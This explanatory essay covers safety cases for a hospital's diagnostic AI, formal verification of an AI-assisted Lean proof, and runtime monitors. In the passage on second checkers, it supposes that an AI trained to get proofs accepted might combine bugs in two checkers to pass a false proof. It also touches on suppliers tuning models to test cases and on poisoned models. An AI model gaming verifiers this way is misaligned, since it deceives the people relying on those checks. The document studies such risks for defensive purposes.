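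The defeater for the first subclaim is serious enough to make the case fail. If 1% of the patients have a torn aorta, the 15,000 cases include about 150 tears. Even if the assistant caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be one tear in 50, or one dangerous answer in 5,000 consultations. That would use up the whole allowance, and missed tears cause far more harm than most mistakes. If k were 50% for tears, they alone would lead to 40 serious injuries per million consultations, four times the total limit. The hospital would have to test the assistant on many more tears or add the guard that compares the blood pressures in both arms. The guard would need its own subclaim because it can't catch every tear.

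The subclaim about clinicians would also be hard to support. In a test with 100 planted errors, doctors could miss no more than about 30 for the hospital to be 95% confident that their true miss rate is below 40%. The doctors in Lahore seem to have missed about 38%.

Meeting the limit may not be enough, because British safety regulation rests on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that an operator may stop reducing a risk when the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Adding a reminder to measure blood pressure in both arms takes almost no effort, so the hospital should do it even if it expects only 9.8 injuries per million.

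### How an engine update breaks the case

Suppose six months later the supplier installs a new, faster version of the inference engine. The weights, prompt and chips stay the same. But all 15,000 test cases ran on the old engine, and the new one might have a different default setting, such as Ollama's penalty for repeated words. The argument relied on the hospital using the same system that was tested, which is no longer true. The subclaim may still be correct, but the hospital no longer has the evidence for it.

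The hospital should keep the old engine until it has repeated the affected tests. If the supplier can't provide the old engine, doctors should stop using the assistant for these patients until the tests are done.

Repeating the main test can take less time than the original. Experts spent 2,500 hours grading the first 15,000 answers, at ten minutes each. The hospital can run the same cases on the new engine and have experts grade only the answers whose medical content has changed. If 2% have changed, grading those 300 answers takes 50 hours. If none of them is dangerous, the new engine has also passed all 15,000 cases. A single dangerous answer would raise the number of cases needed to about 24,000.

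This shortcut depends on a person or program separating answers that have changed in substance from those that are only reworded. A program that overlooked a missing "not" would give the opposite advice the old answer's grade. The cases must also still resemble the hospital's current patients, and the supplier must not have seen the cases, or it could adjust the assistant to do well on them.

The comparison between the live system and the trusted copy needs repeating too, because both have to run the new engine. Someone should first check the new engine's settings against the model's reference settings, since comparing the two copies would not reveal a wrong default that they share. The chip tests need repeating if the new engine uses the chips differently. The measurement of how many mistakes doctors catch does not need repeating if the answers look the same and arrive at the same speed.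 If they are shorter or arrive later, doctors may treat them differently, so the hospital should repeat at least part of that test. The results from shifts without the assistant are unaffected.

### Safety cases that update with the software

A hospital that did all this by hand after every update could fall behind. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard argument for updates. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a given update. To support this claim, the operator shows that the update followed a controlled procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, and that measurements from live use stay within limits set in advance.

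Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), automates more of the work. Each test result becomes a record that a program can read. It lists the property tested, the method, the result, a description, the conditions (which can include software versions) and a link to the evidence. It also includes a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does. Before each release, a program checks whether the system has valid records for everything the safety policy requires, and blocks the release if it doesn't. In the hospital's case, the old engine's records would not match the updated engine, so the update would have to wait for new tests.

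Such a check can only cover what someone has listed. If the records name the engine's version but not its default settings, the check will miss a changed default. A hospital that uses a model on the supplier's servers also can't compute the hash itself and has to trust the hash the supplier provides.

Zhao's rules for combining records also need care. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score. But if both models must be right for the pair to be right, and they fail on different inputs, the pair will be right only 40% of the time. The lower score is a safe estimate only under assumptions about how the models fail together, as with several versions of flight software. Zhao demonstrated the method on a prototype document-retrieval system, which shows that the automatic check can work but not that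 the combined scores are right.

Comparing each version only with the one before can hide a gradual decline. If the assistant were updated every two weeks and each update lowered its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, too little for most hospitals to detect, it would lose almost 8 points in a year without failing a test. The hospital should therefore also compare every new version with the one it originally accepted.

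Live monitoring is slow to detect changes in rare harms. At 100 consultations a day, an assistant that gives dangerous advice once in 5,000 consultations does so about every 50 days. If that rate doubled, the hospital would need many months to distinguish the change from bad luck. It could respond sooner to more common signs of trouble, such as doctors rejecting the assistant's diagnosis more often than before. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that operators still lack the tools and common standards to manage so much changing evidence.

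Updating a safety case continuously is different from letting the assistant learn continuously from its patients. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that a safety case for a system that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The chest-pain assistant avoids this problem because its weights stay fixed between releases.

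### What the published methods add

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines three of the methods the University of York has developed for building safety cases. One covers ethical principles, another an autonomous system in complex surroundings, and the third the machine-learning component. The combined argument is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded, hence BIG. The ethical part addresses a gap in the hospital's illustration. An assistant could cause fewer than ten injuries per million overall and still do much worse for patients who speak little English, whose notes may be less complete.

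York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports in *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* that organisations and regulators actively use its methods for surroundings and for machine learning. The Centre developed these methods itself, and their use supports those two parts of the BIG argument more than the whole. The prostate safety case, which Ibrahim Habli co-wrote, is better evidence that York's general approach works in a hospital, though it follows a simpler procedure than the BIG argument.

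Lee and colleagues at Australia's national science agency reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types that can be reused as templates. A hospital with no safety engineers could use these templates to begin its case and notice missing parts. One useful template covers tasks with no agreed right answer, where the operator argues only that the new system is no worse than the old one.

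Lee and colleagues applied it to a government process for evaluating tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 artificial tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it. Their conclusion that the government can safely adopt the system is too strong. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. Agreement is also weak evidence of quality, because an AI that made the same mistakes as the human reviewer would agree with that reviewer more often.

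Templates also make it easy to write an argument that looks complete but isn't. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the case for a new diagnostic tool's safety is that it resembles one that hospitals have used for two years, and "only the interface has changed". But at Penda's clinics, the interface affected whether clinicians saw the advice. Lee and colleagues do warn that such comparisons need careful justification.

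*Clear, Compelling Arguments* is mainly a critique of safety cases for the most advanced AI models. Feakins and colleagues object that these cases focus on whether a finished model passes tests before release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to identify hazards from the start and record how each decision reduced the risk. Their own example, which covers deceptive models and AI help with weapons of mass destruction, is an illustration that was not written for a real system.

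The criticism applies to a hospital that knows only its assistant's test scores. The hospital could ask how the supplier filtered medical text, which dangerous mistakes it found during training, and what it changed in response. But nobody can yet trace a safety requirement to a language model's weights, so good decisions during development provide less assurance than they would for an aircraft. The hospital still has to rely heavily on tests.

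*Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, published in March 2026 by the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, draws on experience with ships and energy plants. It mainly proposes to model the whole system, including the people and equipment around the AI, divide the risk into manageable parts, and keep the evidence current. This largely agrees with York's approach, and Adelard also advises engineers to examine the whole system before the AI component. DNV says it already works with companies on managing AI risks, but it names no system for which it has completed a safety case. Its view that existing methods provide "a robust starting point" is plausible, though DNV has a commercial interest in it.

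Of these examples, only the prostate case concerns an assistant that doctors have used on patients. Habli also co-wrote the BIG argument and the 2026 critique, so the agreement among the three is not independent support.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe after the aircraft refuelled in the air. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before the fire. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

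*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The manufacturer had written the case without involving the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base, few of whom knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

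The Nimrod safety case wasted money and gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. A hospital could likewise stop looking for faults in its assistant after a year without complaints.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" in the speech. The inquiry recommended that they be short, in plain language, and written with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. It also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations and created an independent military regulator in 2010. But according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later rejected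 risk cases.

The emergency doctors should help write the safety case for the chest-pain assistant. They know, for instance, whether nurses measure blood pressure in both arms during night shifts. A short safety case that the doctors have read would protect patients better than a long one they don't know about.

### Looking for reasons to say no

The Nimrod safety case set out to show that the aircraft was safe, and any safety case invites the same bias. Its writer starts from the desired conclusion and collects evidence for it, often while an employer waits to start using the system. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism from Greenblatt, who works in AI safety research. He argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a good safety case includes gathering evidence about risk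 throughout development. This describes good practice fairly, but it doesn't explain how to prevent bad safety cases.

Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave held it partly responsible for the failure. Reviewers can also check the wrong things. A witness at an earlier inquiry into a British rail disaster said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. A reviewer of the hospital's case should be paid the same whatever they conclude, and should be able to enter new patients' notes into the live assistant, switch it off without warning during a drill, and stop its use if the results are bad.

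Reviewers also need explicit instructions to look for defeaters, since someone who only checks whether a document is complete may never ask whether it is wrong. A second team could, for example, write the strongest argument that the assistant is unsafe. An influential paper on AI safety cases proposed something similar, with risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, but this objection is about the history of the term and gives no reason to think that the combination would work badly.

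Two teams working separately can also estimate how many defeaters remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so it probably finds about half of all defeaters, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about 4. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams will miss some defeaters that are hard for anyone to find.

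The right level of confidence in the whole case is harder to determine. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the five subclaims, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related. To be at least 95% sure that all five are true, however the doubts are related, it would need to be 99% sure of each. The main test would then require about 23,000 clean cases instead of 15,000.

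Even this calculation leaves out hazards that nobody has listed, and a single overall figure could make the hospital more certain than it should be. It would be better for the hospital to publish its confidence in each subclaim and every defeater it has found but not yet answered. A doctor who knows that the assistant is largely untested on torn aortas can then order a scan whatever the assistant recommends.

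## A proof that can be trusted without trusting the AI that found it

A hospital needs a long safety case for its AI assistant partly because nobody can fully check each answer. In mathematics, people can sometimes check an answer fully, and then the author's reliability no longer matters. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof that an AI had helped find, though nobody had yet read it in full.

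The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero), which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

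One of those people was Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and passed. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, which include the hypothesis and a more general form of it. Rubinstein ran six checkers on this version, and they finished without errors a day later.

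Understanding the proof is taking longer. Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still depended on 13 statements that it did not prove.

### How a checker tests each step

A formal proof is one that someone, usually with a computer, has checked down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are a = 2m and b = 2n, then

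a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

which is even. The first equality replaces a and b with their definitions, and the second uses the rule for taking out a common factor. A checker confirms that each step follows from a permitted rule. If an AI wrote 2(m × n) at the end, no rule would allow the step, and the checker would reject the proof.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It doesn't search for proofs or judge whether a claim is plausible. The software that helps people and AIs write proofs can have many bugs without undermining trust in the proof, because the kernel checks whatever that software produces.

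This makes faults in the AI harmless to the result. If a defective chip or a bug in the inference engine makes Claude output a wrong token, either the altered proof is invalid and the kernel rejects it, or it is still valid. An AI that wrote 999 false proofs for every correct one would be slow and expensive, but the proof that passed would be as good as any other. A diagnostic assistant with that record would be useless, because nobody could easily pick out its correct answer.

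Factoring a large number is a simpler example. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole reportedly took three years of Sundays to find the two factors, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying, without knowing how he found them. Multiplying confirms only that the two factors give the original number. Finding out whether either factor can be divided further needs a different check.

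### What the guarantee still depends on

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. For a Lean proof, it includes the kernel, the machine that runs it, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and the claim people care about.

The kernel has failed before. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel had not checked one part of certain complicated definitions. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

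A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false disproof. Its author had written it separately in another programming language, and it did check the part that the kernel overlooked. But the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who helped pioneer this kind of software, used the episode to question the value of second checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the kernel had missed.

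That was on 30 July. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialised in security had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is therefore useful, but as with separately written flight software, nobody can assume that the two fail independently. Someone who wants a false proof to pass can look for a bug in each checker and combine them. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might do this too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls that concern theoretical and has not seen an AI agent try it without being asked.

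A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, and its correctness proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, provided standard set theory contains no contradiction. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions could still have a bug, so Breitner also had an AI translate the checker into another language, Rust. Another proof shows that the translation follows the same algorithm.

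Relying on con-leche is somewhat circular, because Lean's ordinary kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and Claude worked on both con-leche and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It therefore helps that nanoda, a checker written by Chris Bailey, agreed with con-leche. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche took a little over three minutes on the full proof and nanoda took about 28 minutes.

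Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean cut up text, which made the editor show blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof. The bug affected version 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so a successful compilation was not enough. The communities also exported the proof as plain data, so that no code hidden in the source files could interfere, and ran separate checkers on the export. A random hardware fault is unlikely to explain the checkers' agreement, because it would have had to produce the same false result on many machines.

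The axioms are the statements a proof may assume. An AI could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by adding it as an axiom, and the kernel would accept this because each step would be valid. Rubinstein and Sutherland therefore listed every axiom behind the five theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones.

### Proving the wrong statement

The hardest part of the trusted base to check by machine is whether the formal statement means what it is intended to mean. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. The false version uses Lean's usual symbol for whole numbers, which includes zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. It still compiles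 as a statement, although no valid proof of it could exist.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis once had a similar weakness. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) recounts that the first version of the statement overlooked this point. Had the assigned value been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The present version is

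if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

Experts had vetted this statement and the definitions behind it before Alpöge's proof appeared. Two programs then confirmed that the proof proved exactly this statement. People therefore had to understand only one line and the definitions it uses, because the checkers could verify the other 17 million lines.

Other theorems need much longer statements. Xena reports that a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. Of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated it, but a reader who saw only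 that the code had passed Lean's check could easily assume so.

Checking a proof also doesn't check an explanation written beside it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two arguments do not correspond. The theorem is still proved, because the Lean argument is valid. The same thing could happen in medicine if a program confirms that a dose is within the limit and the assistant adds a false reason for choosing it. A doctor who sees "checked" on the screen might believe the reason as well.

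### Which medical advice a simple program can check

Software can check some medical advice without any information about the AI that produced it, just as it can check the factors of a large number. The table gives three examples.

| Advice | What a simple program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Give 300 mg twice a day" | The dose is within the limit for the recorded weight and kidney function | Whether the record is right and the patient needs the drug |
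| "These six drugs are safe together" | None of the 15 possible pairs is on a list of dangerous combinations | Effects missing from the list, and drugs the patient did not mention |
| "This patient has sepsis" | The test results meet a scoring rule | Whether an infection is the cause |

Doctors define sepsis as life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. A program can add up points for failing organs, but bleeding or a drug can also produce a high score. No list of measurements fully captures "caused by", so there is no complete formal statement for a checker to test. Even if there were, a proof would only show that the diagnosis followed from what staff had recorded. A valid proof about the man with chest pain would be useless if it relied on a mistaken blood pressure.

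The knowledge-graph program tested against poisoned medical models has the same limitation. For a torn aorta, the best check is a scan, which examines the patient directly and doesn't depend on how the assistant reached its suggestion.

The benefit of simple checks depends on how much of the dangerous advice they cover. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in one consultation in 5,000, and wrong doses and drug combinations account for 30% of it. A program that caught all of these would reduce the rate to about one in 7,100. That is a worthwhile improvement for software that a hospital could test thoroughly, but most of the dangerous advice would still get through.

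The program also has to withhold approval when it cannot complete a check. Older versions of con-leche did not support one kind of definition in the Riemann proof, so they gave no verdict. A dose checker should likewise not approve an order if the patient's weight is missing. If it skipped the check and showed a green tick, staff might trust an unchecked dose.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor, like the guard that compares the blood pressures in both arms, blocks any action by the running system that breaks a simple rule. If the rule is simple enough, engineers can prove what the monitor guarantees, whatever the AI does.

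Suppose an AI chooses the doses of a drug that becomes toxic above 20 mg per litre of blood. (The figures are invented.) In every patient, the drug spreads through the equivalent of at least 30 litres of blood, and the body removes at least half of it every 12 hours. A monitor blocks any dose above 300 mg and any dose less than 12 hours after the last one.

A patient starts with none of the drug, and each dose adds at most 300/30 = 10 mg per litre. If the level is at most 10 just before a dose, it is at most 20 just after. Twelve hours later it has fallen to 10 or less, so the same argument applies to the next dose. The level can therefore never exceed 20. This proof covers every possible sequence of orders by the AI, whereas testing could only put an upper limit on how often overdoses happen.

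The guarantee holds only if every dose goes through the monitor. This assumption fails if a nurse gives an extra dose and records it only on paper, or if another hospital gave one that morning. The software and the pump also have to carry out the rule correctly, so they are part of the trusted base.

A monitor that blocks overdoses doesn't ensure treatment. An AI could follow this rule by never ordering the drug, and the patient might die. Engineers therefore often give a monitor a simple backup to switch to when it blocks an action. An aircraft might return to a basic autopilot, while a hospital could send the blocked order to a pharmacist. The monitor's limits also have to allow normal care, or blocked orders would often delay treatment.

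### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems that act in much more complicated surroundings. It requires three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

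In the dosing example, the world model consists of the assumptions about how the drug spreads and how fast the body removes it. The specification is that the drug's level never exceeds 20 mg per litre. The verifier would check the argument about successive doses. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, because certainty often cannot be achieved.

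The main objection is that nobody can verify a world model of medicine or society. Suppose a patient with failing kidneys takes 36 hours to remove half of the drug. About 79% of it is then left after 12 hours, and with repeated doses of 300 mg the peak level rises towards

10 / (1 − 0.794) ≈ 48.5 mg per litre

which is more than twice the toxic level. Every step of the proof is still valid, and a checker would still accept it, but one of its assumptions is false for this patient. Society is harder still to model. No accepted equations predict how a doctor's attention will change after a year with an assistant, or how millions of people will act on its advice.

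Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model does not have to be complete or exact. It can include uncertainty and cover everything that might plausibly happen. In the example, engineers could assume that some patients need 36 hours to remove half the drug. The proof would then hold again, but only if the monitor lowered the maximum dose to about 123 mg, which might be too little to help most patients. A hospital would do better to use separate limits for patients with poor kidney function, as long as someone measures each patient's kidney function.

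They also suggest checking during use whether the world behaves as the model predicts, and switching to a safe mode if it doesn't. Here, a blood test before each dose could stop treatment whenever the level was above 10. This would protect the patient with failing kidneys even if nobody knew about the condition. It works because the test can measure the relevant quantity in time to prevent harm. No similar check would reveal a missed torn aorta unless someone ordered a scan.

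They also reply that AI can help people write the models and proofs. This argument has become much more convincing since 2024. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Faster proofs would let engineers use more detailed models and repeat the verification after every update. But researchers would still have to measure how fast real patients clear a drug, and people would still have to decide which risks are acceptable.

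The reply is strong for narrow tasks with well-understood quantities, such as limiting a dose, but weak for general medical advice, where it is hard to say what a good answer is and to know enough about the patient.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million and Dalrymple as its director. Its 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems propose to do. ARIA also planned to test the approach on practical problems such as running energy networks. A power network is a sensible place to start, because engineers have good equations for how electricity flows through it and sensors that show within seconds when those equations are wrong.
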